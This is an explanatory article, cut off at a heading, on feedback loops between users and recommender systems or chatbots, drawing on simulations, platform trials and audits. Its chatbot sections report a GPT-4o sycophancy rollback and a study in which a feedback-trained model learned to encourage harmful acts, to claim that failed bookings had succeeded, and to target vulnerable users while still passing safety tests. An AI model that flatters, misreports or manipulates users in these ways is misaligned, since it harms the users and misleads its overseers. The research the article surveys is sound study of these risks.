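# Feedback loops between users and recommender systems or chatbots

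## What the loop between a user and a system consists of

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as videos, posts or products for each user, usually by predicting what that user will respond to. A chatbot, or conversational system, is software that replies to a user in natural language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Both kinds of system form a feedback loop with their users, in which a user's behaviour changes what the system shows or says, and that output changes the user's later behaviour.

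The idea of a feedback loop is older than recommender systems and chatbots. In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, Trilling (2024) traces it to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things, and recounts that by 1957 media researchers were applying it to journalists who adjust their choices to their audience. Public debate has preferred metaphors such as the "echo chamber", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2001, and the "filter bubble", which the activist Eli Pariser coined ten years later. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) complained that almost every study defines these terms differently, which makes the findings impossible to compare. They proposed that researchers measure each link in the loop instead.

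### How a system picks its next output

Users seldom rate anything, so recommenders rely mostly on records of purchases, searches and time spent on each item. A model uses these records to compute a score for each pairing of user and item, and the system shows the items with the highest scores (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). One classic method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and fits the lists to past interactions. To get a score, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. If a film has 0.8 for comedy and 0.1 for horror, and a user has 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. In practice, the model learns the dimensions from the data and nobody labels them. Because the numbers are fitted to everyone's interactions, one person's clicks affect what strangers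 see. Neural networks now do most of this work, but many still multiply and add lists of numbers in this way to choose a shortlist of items for each user.

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the feed of LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. The system first gathers candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then estimates how likely the member is to take each of several actions, such as lingering on a post past a set time, or liking, commenting on or sharing it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total, then applies some business rules. The social network X ranks posts in a similar way, using 15 predicted actions, which PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists. X (2026) gives negative weights to blocks,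 mutes and reports, so posts that seem likely to provoke them rank lower.

A chatbot writes its replies instead of sorting a stock of existing items. The language model takes in the conversation so far, computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. The main trace it uses is therefore the user's own wording, including whatever that wording takes for granted. Two other traces come from outside the conversation: stored information about the user from earlier chats, and users' ratings of earlier replies, which developers can use in training. Personalisation means using stored or inferred information about a user to fit a system's output to that user. Recommenders have done this from the start, and chatbots now do a good deal of it.

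### What the user sees, does and wants

Stray and colleagues separate three quantities that the word "loop" tends to merge: what the system shows, what the user engages with, and what the user thinks or wants. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent or return visits. A preference shift is a change in what the user wants, not in what the system shows, so a feed can narrow sharply without one.

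Platforms log the first two quantities automatically, but they have to infer the third or ask users about it, and engagement is a poor proxy for it. YouTube learned in 2011 that people who click on a video do not necessarily watch it. It now also surveys viewers, because watch time is not the same as satisfaction. In a test on live traffic, LinkedIn's new ranking model increased time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% compared with the old model, but neither figure measures whether members were glad of the extra time.

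Engagement doesn't always match what people want, for several reasons. People can only engage with what they see, so a missing click may mean no interest or no opportunity. People also act from habit, a response learned by repetition in a stable setting and triggered by a familiar cue with little deliberation, such as taking out a phone when the bus arrives. Wanting an experience (the drive to seek it) can also differ from liking it (the pleasure taken in it). Finally, some recorded actions are deliberate self-presentation, in which people describe or display themselves to an audience, which may be other people, an algorithm or a chatbot. For example, someone who skips a video to keep its topic out of tomorrow's feed is presenting themselves to the recommendation algorithm.

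A loop may change the person or only the system's record of the person. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate types of loop. In one of the paper's simulations, the loop changed only the record and made it more accurate. The recommender began by underestimating one group's interest in an item. The group's real interest stayed fixed while each round of recommendations added observations, and the error fell to about zero after 50,000 steps. This happened only because the simulation supplied accurate observations.

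The algorithm also controls less of the cycle than the metaphors suggest. Stray and colleagues point out that it sets only one of the three links, the one from engagement to what the system shows. The other two links depend on people's psychology and the rest of their lives, which shape how what they see affects their thoughts and how their thoughts affect their engagement.

### Three timescales

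The fastest loop runs within one session or conversation. When YouTube suggests what to play next, it relies mainly on the video now playing, while its homepage relies mostly on watch history. In a chat, each message joins the text from which the model computes the next reply, so a false premise in the opening message can affect twenty replies even if the system stores nothing. Not every product responds this quickly. On LinkedIn, a member who lingers over one post is more likely to linger over others in the same visit, but those reactions are not yet available when the ranking model scores the visit's posts. LinkedIn's engineers therefore shuffled the order of posts within each visit during training so that the model would not learn to depend on those reactions.

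A slower loop runs across sessions, through history or memory. LinkedIn's model receives up to 1,000 of the posts a member saw most recently, from a year of data, along with how the member responded to each. ChatGPT gained a memory in April 2024, which at first mainly stored facts that users told it to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later system, in which a background process builds a picture of the user from many past chats. Users can read and correct a summary of this picture. The effects can be mild, as in OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, where a passing mention of Thai food influences a later lunch suggestion.

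Retraining changes the model itself, for everyone. LinkedIn updates its ranking model daily. Very active members supply most of each day's data, although Hertel and colleagues have seen no evidence so far that this makes the model worse for other members. ChatGPT's model changes less often, with five major updates in roughly the year after May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training rates sample replies on several measures and makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to those measures. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or affirm users beyond what the facts or good advice warrant. The company thought the thumbs data, combined with other changes, had probably amplified the problem. Conversations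 can also be used for training unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

### One loop worked through

Take a feed with two types of item, A and B. The user clicks 60% of the A items that appear and 40% of the B items, and this taste never changes. The feed starts half and half. After each round, the system sets A's share of the next feed equal to A's share of the clicks. If A's share is now s, its next share is

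0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s)).

With 100 items in the first round, the user clicks 30 of the 50 A items and 20 of the 50 B items. A has 30 of the 50 clicks, so the next feed is 60% A. The user then clicks 36 of the 60 A items and 16 of the 40 B items, so the third feed is 69% A. The ratio of A to B grows by half in every round. A's share reaches 77% after three rounds and passes 98% after ten.

This is a reinforcing loop, in which a small change grows with each round. By the tenth round, nearly 99% of the user's clicks land on A, so anyone who looked only at the clicks would conclude that the user had almost no interest in B. Yet the user would still click 60% of the A items and 40% of the B items the feed showed, and dividing each type's clicks by its appearances recovers these rates. B would disappear faster in a system that always showed only the type with the highest score, which would drop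 B after a single round.

If the user instead tires of A as it fills more of the feed, A's click rate becomes 0.9 minus 0.6 times its share, while B's stays at 0.4. At an even split, A's rate is 0.6, as before, so the first step is the same. When A fills 60% of the feed, its rate drops to 0.54, and it keeps falling as A's share grows.

| Rounds completed | A's share, constant click rate | A's share, click rate falls with exposure |
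|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 67% |
| 3 | 77% | 72% |
| 5 | 88% | 77% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 83% |

The share of type A items, s, stops changing when the two click rates are equal. Setting 0.9 − 0.6s = 0.4 gives s = 5/6, or about 83%. A feed that begins at 95% A drifts down towards the same point. This is a balancing loop, in which departures from a resting point shrink. The mechanism here is habituation, the fading of a response, such as pleasure, when an experience is repeated. Trilling gives the thermostat as the classic balancing loop, and adds the user who grows bored with recommendations that are too alike and goes elsewhere. At the resting point, five items in six are still type A, which is not necessarily the mix the user would have chosen.

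Engineers call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative". Pagan and colleagues note that this causes confusion because other fields use "negative" for loops with bad results.

In both versions the user's underlying tastes do not change. Even in the second, cutting A back to half the feed would restore its click rate to 60%. In some other models, exposure changes the tastes themselves, so the harm or benefit may persist after the feed that caused it has changed.

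In a larger simulation, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening and ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them every month. Each user's consumption became less varied over time. Demand across all users became more concentrated on popular items, but the increase slowed and seemed to approach a limit. Individual variety fell at every level of reliance on the recommender, from none to total, so the recommender cannot be the whole cause. The simulated users' own choices probably contributed, because 40% of the items they considered when choosing for themselves came from their past favourites.

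### Selection and influence

Researchers don't know real users' click rates and often have only a correlation to work from. In an invented example, a December survey of 1,000 people finds that 60 of 200 heavy chatbot users (30%) are in distress, compared with 80 of 800 light users (10%). Heavy use could have caused distress, or distress could have led people to use the chatbot more.

In one history, all 140 distressed people were already distressed in January, before any of them had opened the app, and they took to it more readily than others did. This is called selection, because people of a certain kind choose to use the app. In the other history, 10% of each group was distressed in January, and heavy use then caused distress in 40 more people. A change caused by use is called influence. Both histories produce the same December figures, so no analysis of those figures alone can distinguish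 between them or rule out a third cause, such as a lost job that leads to both distress and more free time.

A longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over time, would distinguish the two histories because it would include the January answers. It would not rule out the lost job as an explanation if that happened in March. To do that, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to more or less use. To study persistence, which is how much of an effect remains after its cause stops, they also need to keep measuring after the exposure ends.

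Selection can also look like influence across a whole platform. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users left if the system did not recommend a certain item to them, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 of about 1,000 users to 89. The final user base was keener on the item than the original one, though no individual had changed. Selection and influence can occur together. In the communication researcher Michael Slater's model of "reinforcing spirals", which Trilling discusses, media use and attitudes strengthen each other from one measurement to the next.

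Three views of the loop differ on what mainly drives it. The first is that systems change their users, because what people see or read over months alters what they believe and want. The second is that users drive the loop, and the system mostly follows the tastes and purposes they bring to it. The third is that repeated use builds habits people do not endorse, so they keep coming back whether or not they still want what they find.

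## The view that systems change their users

In the example feed above, the mix of items changed but the user's taste did not. The first view of the loop holds that tastes change too. It claims that repeated exposure changes how much people want something, and that training for engagement or approval favours systems that use this effect, whether or not anyone intends it. Most of the support comes from mathematical models and simulations. Researchers can set and track a simulated user's true preferences, which no platform can do with real people.

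### Tastes that drift

In a simple model, a number m measures a person's interest in a topic, positive for liking and negative for dislike. Each time the feed shows an item on the topic, the person clicks with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)). A click raises m by 0.1, and ignoring the item lowers it by 0.1. The expected change in m after one showing is therefore 0.1 × (2 × click probability − 1).

| Interest m | Chance of a click | Expected change in m |
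|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −0.076 |
| −0.2 | 45% | −0.010 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | +0.010 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.046 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.076 |

A slight liking or dislike tends to grow, and it grows faster as it gets larger. Luck matters most at the start, because a single showing moves m by 0.1, ten times the expected drift at m = 0.2. Under this rule, about 74% of people who start at m = 0.2 develop an interest that grows without limit, while the other 26% come to dislike the topic. For someone who reaches m = 1, the chance of unlimited growth is 99.9%. One of two people with identical initial tastes can therefore come to like the topic while the other comes to dislike it.

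The rule is a simplified version of one that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind studied in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They called a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, and they proved two results about an item that the system keeps showing. If interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold, and some chance of falling when it is below, it will eventually pass any limit, though it may come back ("weak" degeneracy). If the steps are also bounded in size, and the average step stays clearly upward at high interest and clearly downward at low interest, interest will eventually rise or fall without limit and not come back ("strong" degeneracy). The scale is unlimited only for convenience, and on a bounded scale degenerate interest moves toward one of the ends.

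Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with the system showing five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. They compared five recommenders. One chose at random, one used the user's exact current interests, one used the strength of each item's effect on the user's interests, and two learned from clicks while still trying out less familiar items. All except the random one quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Interests drifted fastest under the recommender that used each item's effect, followed by the one that used current interests. Adding a little noise to the recommender that used current interests sped up the drift, because chance exposure uncovered items more prone to runaway interest than the user's first favourites. Random recommendations also produced drift, but slowly. Jiang and colleagues concluded that whether interest degenerates depends on the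 user's own dynamics, and that the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

Two years later, researchers at Harvard and Facebook objected that this model treated items as unrelated, so that a click on one horror film revealed nothing about the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, used matrix factorisation instead, so a click on one item also changes the scores of similar ones. In their model, a score s gives a predicted chance of liking the item of 1/(1 + exp(−s)). They assumed that the user's real chance always lies a little further from 50% than the prediction does. For positive scores the gap is

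γ × (1 − predicted chance) × 2.33 × s × exp(−s²),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence. With γ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the system predicts 62% and the real figure is 79%. At s = 2 the two are 88.1% and 88.6%, because people with settled opinions hardly move.

After each round the system adjusts the user's profile, a list of numbers, to fit the latest clicks, which raises the scores of items the user likes. But the real chance depends on the score, so it rises too, and the prediction never matches it. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the adjusting stops only at a profile of all zeros, which represents a user with no leanings. From any other starting point, the profile's numbers grow in overall size every round, provided the items vary along every dimension. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, predicted liking moved towards 0% or 100%. Even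 when "problematic" items made up only 0.1% of a synthetic catalogue, their share of a receptive user's recommendations kept rising, partly because of borderline items that resembled both problematic and ordinary ones.

The same team ran a trial on Facebook's video recommender with users for whom videos with likely borderline nudity, which broke no rules, averaged more than 25% of a week's viewing. They multiplied those videos' scores by 0.1 for a treatment group of 37,000 and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of the material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The feed had evidently been showing these users more borderline video than their engagement justified. The trial changed what users saw but didn't measure whether the feed had changed their tastes. If the feed had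 amplified their liking for such videos, showing fewer of them should have reduced engagement, unless people watch this material without liking or commenting on it.

### What a system gains by changing its users

In the models described so far, drift is a by-product of showing people what they will probably click. According to the incentive argument, shifting people's tastes can also be the best available way to raise a system's score.

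Suppose a user always clicks on 60% of cookery videos. The same user starts by clicking on 50% of celebrity gossip videos, but each one shown raises that rate by five percentage points. A system built to maximise the chance of the next click shows cookery every time and gets an average of six clicks in ten rounds. A system built to maximise clicks over all ten rounds shows gossip every time. It gets fewer clicks at first, but catches up after five rounds and averages 7.25 clicks by the end. The second system makes the user fonder of gossip, although it, like the first, was built only to get clicks.

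*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon, in which a learning algorithm's outputs change the data it later receives. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing what individuals like or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

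A natural defence is to train the system only on immediate results, so that it gains nothing from shaping a user's future taste. Krueger and colleagues tested this defence in a small game in which a learner plays repeatedly against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a learner trained only on the current round should always defect. Ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, even though each one's own training still counted only the current round, because the selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. The defence also failed with a standard learning method that had no selection step, which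 cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

Another experiment repeated the comparison with a toy news recommender. Showing an article to a simulated reader raised that reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the selection step added, predictions became accurate sooner, readers' interests shifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. At any accuracy above 60%, the selected recommenders had caused more change than the ordinary ones. Below that level they had caused less, so only fairly accurate recommenders seem to have benefited from the chance to change their readers.

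Companies select among systems in much the same way. A firm that tests several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the best retention is selecting for long-run results, whatever each version was trained to predict. Short-sighted training may therefore fail as a safeguard without anyone noticing that the target has changed.

By 2022 some platforms were also deliberately designing recommenders to look further ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) pointed to work at YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a long-run reward. They simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle, starting near 130°. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The simulated users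 also tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected the system to offer. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the whole run. The researchers then valued each user's choices by three standards.

| Standard for valuing the user's choices | Step-by-step recommender | Long-run recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
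| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-run recommender produced 31% more engagement, but the items users chose had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. Measuring engagement alone would have made this look like a clear success. The step-by-step recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly, so short-sighted training reduces the problem without removing it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged choosing a setting in which the long-run system would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and that real settings may differ. They also tested a penalty on such shifts, a remedy considered later.

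### From clicks to approval

Chatbot makers can get similar signals from whether users keep talking and whether they approve of a reply. By 2023, Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters cast as friends, mentors or fictional figures, was training on both. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) built a reward model, a second program that scores possible replies. They trained versions of it on whether the user continued the conversation, whether the user asked for a different reply, and star ratings. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all. In live use, the chatbot drafted several replies and the app displayed the one with the highest score.

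The company compared this with the same chatbot without the reward model, in groups of at least 10,000 new users. Conversations grew by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%. Conversations kept getting longer as the reward model was trained on more data, with an increase of about 50% at 24 million examples and no sign of levelling off. Because the users were real, this is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that optimising for engagement changes what people do. It does not establish that users came to want something different, since a chatbot that was more enjoyable to talk to would produce the same figures. Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations as a sign of enjoyment without testing whether they were. They planned to use each round of conversations to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model, which would close the feedback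 loop.

The next year, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) simulated such a loop. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users and give thumbs up or down. After each batch of conversations, they retrained the chatbot to favour the kinds of reply that had been rated well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining and became more extreme. When users voiced a strong desire to take drugs or commit theft and rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to report that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user could not see the error and disliked hearing about one.

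In one of the tests, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly raised the share who went ahead. Training had rewarded it for changing users' decisions because the change led to better ratings. Williams and colleagues called this set-up unrealistic, since few people would respond this way.

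In a further experiment, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-style chats responsive to harmful encouragement, and included hints in each user's background, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that minority and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to remove the behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

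These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiments show a chatbot learning to exploit weaknesses that users already have, not creating new ones over months. Five months after the study appeared, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The sycophancy was unintended, and the approval signal probably contributed to it. The episode suggests that rewarding approval can change a system in public use, but the update was not live long enough to reveal much about its effects on users.

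### Simulations of variety

Researchers have also used simulations to test whether the loop narrows what people consume. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt concluded that it does in their 2018 paper, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. "Confounding" here means that the recommender learns from choices it has already influenced and cannot separate its own effect from the user's taste. Later simulation studies have drawn finer distinctions, especially between variety in one person's consumption and variety across a population.

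Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (October 2025) that the loop makes individual purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on fewer products. They simulated two years of shopping by 2,191 Amazon customers. They varied the adoption rate, the chance that a shopper picks from the recommended list, from 0 to 100%. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone buys every item on their personal list equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. After two years, the average individual coefficient was 11% to 35% lower at full adoption than at none, depending on the recommender. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the difference. The overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled under one recommender and fell by a third under another.

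The same group's February 2026 study, introduced earlier, found that individual variety erodes. This appears to conflict with the 2025 finding, but the two are compatible because the earlier one compares users with each other and the later one compares users with their own past consumption. Suppose the average coefficient rises over two years from 0.5 to 0.6 among people who ignore recommendations, and from 0.4 to 0.5 among people who always follow them. At the end, the followers have more varied consumption than the others, as the 2025 study found, but both groups' consumption has become less varied, as the 2026 study found. Barlacchi and colleagues now call the apparent gain in variety illusory, since a higher adoption rate changes a user's starting level but not the downward trend.

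As a claim about the recommender's effect, that goes too far, because variety fell even at zero adoption. Compared with zero adoption, using the recommender mostly increased individuals' variety, strongly in the music data and weakly in the Amazon data. Even this gain may be less substantial than it looks, because in the music simulation one recommender's higher variety came from people spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played.

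The measure itself may also create some of the decline, because it covers only items a person has already bought and counts the whole history. For a shopper whose taste never changes and who picks tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%, the coefficient is 0 after one purchase and about 0.3 after a hundred. The effect would be smaller for the simulated customers, who began with six months of history, but it would be in the same direction as the reported erosion.

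The evidence for concentration across the population is firmer. In the 2026 study's Amazon data, the collective coefficient under one recommender was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. Growing histories cannot easily explain this difference, because both runs lasted equally long. The music data showed much weaker concentration, and listeners grew only slightly more alike. How much a recommender makes its users alike therefore seems to depend on the catalogue and the algorithm.

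### Do the models assume their conclusion?

Each of these models includes a rule for how users respond, and critics can fairly say that this rule largely determines the results. Krueger and colleagues stated that shifts happen in their news simulation "by construction". Kalimeris and colleagues assumed that actual liking always exceeds predicted liking, and their proof that tastes never settle depends on that gap.

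The opening example gives the opposite result if the signs are reversed. If a click lowered m by 0.1 and ignoring the item raised it, interest would return towards zero from either side, as it does when people tire of something. In Jiang and colleagues' own simulation, a click reduces interest in about half of the items, because they drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They wrote that interest in every item diverges permanently, but their theorem does not cover the items for which clicks reduce interest, because frequent clicks at high interest push it back down. In a simpler version of their model, next interest equals (1 + k) times current interest plus a constant. Interest then diverges when k is above 0 and settles at a fixed value when k is between −2 and 0, but mathematics alone cannot establish which k describes a person.

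Users may also notice the drift and resist it. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) modelled people who are drawn back towards their original opinion and who click less once they have moved too far from it. For example, an opinion might start at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the system always recommends content at 1. Each click sets the new opinion to a mixture of 50% original opinion, 30% current opinion and 20% recommendation. Someone who always clicks settles at about 0.29. Someone who halves their chance of clicking whenever their opinion is 0.1 or more from where it started clicks less and less often and settles back near 0. However, the model conveniently assumes that users remember their original opinion and prefer it, whereas people whose tastes have shifted may see nothing to correct.

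Some recent simulations use language models to play the users instead of a hand-written response rule. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes one, called RecLoop, which collects the simulated users' reactions and retrains the recommender on them after every cycle. The reactions are richer than a single equation allows, but they still need checking against people, because the way a language model simulates a bored viewer is also an assumption, and it is harder to inspect than a written rule.

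Defenders of the view have a good reply to part of this criticism. They do not need most people or items to follow the runaway rule, because a system that optimises for response will find the ones that do. About half the items in Jiang and colleagues' simulation were self-limiting, but the recommenders still converged on the five that reinforced themselves most. Kalimeris and colleagues' system ended up recommending content that made up a thousandth of the catalogue, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot identified the vulnerable 2% of users. In each case, the average user or item would have given little sign of a problem.

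The reply still depends on systems being able to change some real users enough, and for long enough, to matter. Simulations cannot show how large or lasting those changes are. Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating this from platforms' logs, by training a model to infer how tastes change from the choices people make. The method requires an assumption about how tastes produce choices, and its estimates cannot be checked against people's true preferences, because no record of those exists. Field experiments that change real feeds and then survey the users come closer to measuring how people respond.

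## The view that users drive the loop

On the second view, the system mostly follows its users. They notice how a feed responds to them, try to steer it, and lose interest when it becomes repetitive. In most of the simulations described so far, users only react to what the recommender shows.

Supporters of this view ask what people would have done without the recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, sees a hat recommended and clicks on it. By counting such clicks, analysts had credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But a shopper preparing for winter might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation only saved them the search.

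### Replaying a real user's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about political videos in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used bots, programs that logged in to YouTube and watched videos according to a rule. The viewing histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research firm Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.

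For each of 125 users, four bots first watched 60 videos the person had watched, in the same order, so YouTube had the same viewing history for all four. One bot then continued through the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored each video's partisanship by its channel, with zero as the political centre and positive scores to the right. They subtracted the score of each recommendation-only path from the score of the person's own path and called the difference the user's "preference".

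The paths hardly differed for centrist viewers, but viewers of far-right channels went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations, under all three rules. Each far-right video in the first 60 increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty such videos add 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of the videos' scores. The difference did not change as the bots watched more videos, and a repeat with far-left viewers gave similar results.

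The researchers also tested whether YouTube overreacts to a short binge. People who had just watched several far-right videos close together tended to watch more of them afterwards, but bots that had the same history and then followed recommendations watched fewer than the people did. The binge seems to have reflected a change in what the person wanted.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". Their comparison between users and bots doesn't fully support this. Suppose 6 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right and a user clicks only on those. A bot choosing at random watches far-right videos a fifth of the time, and the whole difference between the two is attributed to the user's preference. Yet the user found every one of those videos through the recommender. The experiment is good evidence that YouTube was not pulling passive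 viewers towards the extremes, but it cannot establish how much extreme video the same people would have watched if YouTube had recommended none.

### Who reaches extreme channels

Records of how people arrive at a video help to fill this gap. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had 1,181 US adults install a browser extension between July and December 2020. It logged the YouTube videos they opened and the recommendations shown alongside. The researchers used existing lists to identify extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

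Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Fewer than 2% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching each type. Most views came from people who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type (93% for alternative channels and 85% for extremist ones). About half of the views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, not much more than the 41–42% for other videos.

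These viewers also had distinctive attitudes before the tracking began. In a 2018 survey, many participants had answered questions that measured hostility to women. The researchers' statistical model predicted that people with the highest hostility score would spend 383 minutes a week on alternative channels, and those with the lowest less than half a minute.

To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn.

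| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The final figures are tiny as a share of viewing, but 3% of American adults is several million people, and the researchers describe their estimate as a lower bound. Someone who entered this way and then subscribed would also stop meeting the conditions. The recommender would then offer them many more alternative videos, because 48% of the recommendations beside such videos led to more of them.

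Both studies describe YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to show less borderline material. The results therefore do not refute claims about the earlier version, which researchers cannot rerun.

More recent audits complicate the idea that feeds simply reflect demand. *MythTriage* (2025) followed chains of YouTube recommendations that started with opioid addiction, and found that they drifted off topic rather than leading further into myths. Videos supporting myths about the condition fell from 4.9% of recommendations at the first step to 0.3% at the fifth. Videos opposing the myths also fell, from 16.4% to 1.3%, because YouTube increasingly recommended unrelated material.

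Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated TikTok accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They set up most of them to follow cooking and one contested topic, with a stance for or against it. They used a language model to check from each video's description and transcript whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched and skipped the rest.

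Among accounts that behaved alike, TikTok strongly reinforced an interest in US politics, while cooking tended to displace topics such as vaccines and climate change. If feeds only reflected demand, these accounts should have been able to pursue any topic equally well. Feeds generally favoured the account's own stance, but political feeds also drifted towards content opposing the right. By contrast, some audits around the 2024 US election had found a tilt towards the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may explain the drift they saw. The supply of videos and the platform's policies could also produce differences between topics.

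### Steering the feed

Some users try to shape their feeds deliberately. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so nothing they did affected which songs came next.

Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers were studying the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

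People who thought likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those who thought listening time mattered rated 6.4. Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more ratings and make three more quick skips per session, and to spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the system more about their taste.

Participants who were told that likes mattered may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The information about likes had a similar effect whether or not people expected recommendations, and those who expected none had no reason to try to shape a future feed. They may have been complying with the instructions or following a habit learned on services such as Spotify. Compliance is less likely to explain the effect of expecting recommendations, because the instructions about recommendations did not suggest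 any particular behaviour.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants clearly described steering the feeds they use outside the study. This figure is a rough average, because ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times and the results varied widely. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they expected to get bored if the feed played too many similar ones.

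### Why clicks can mislead

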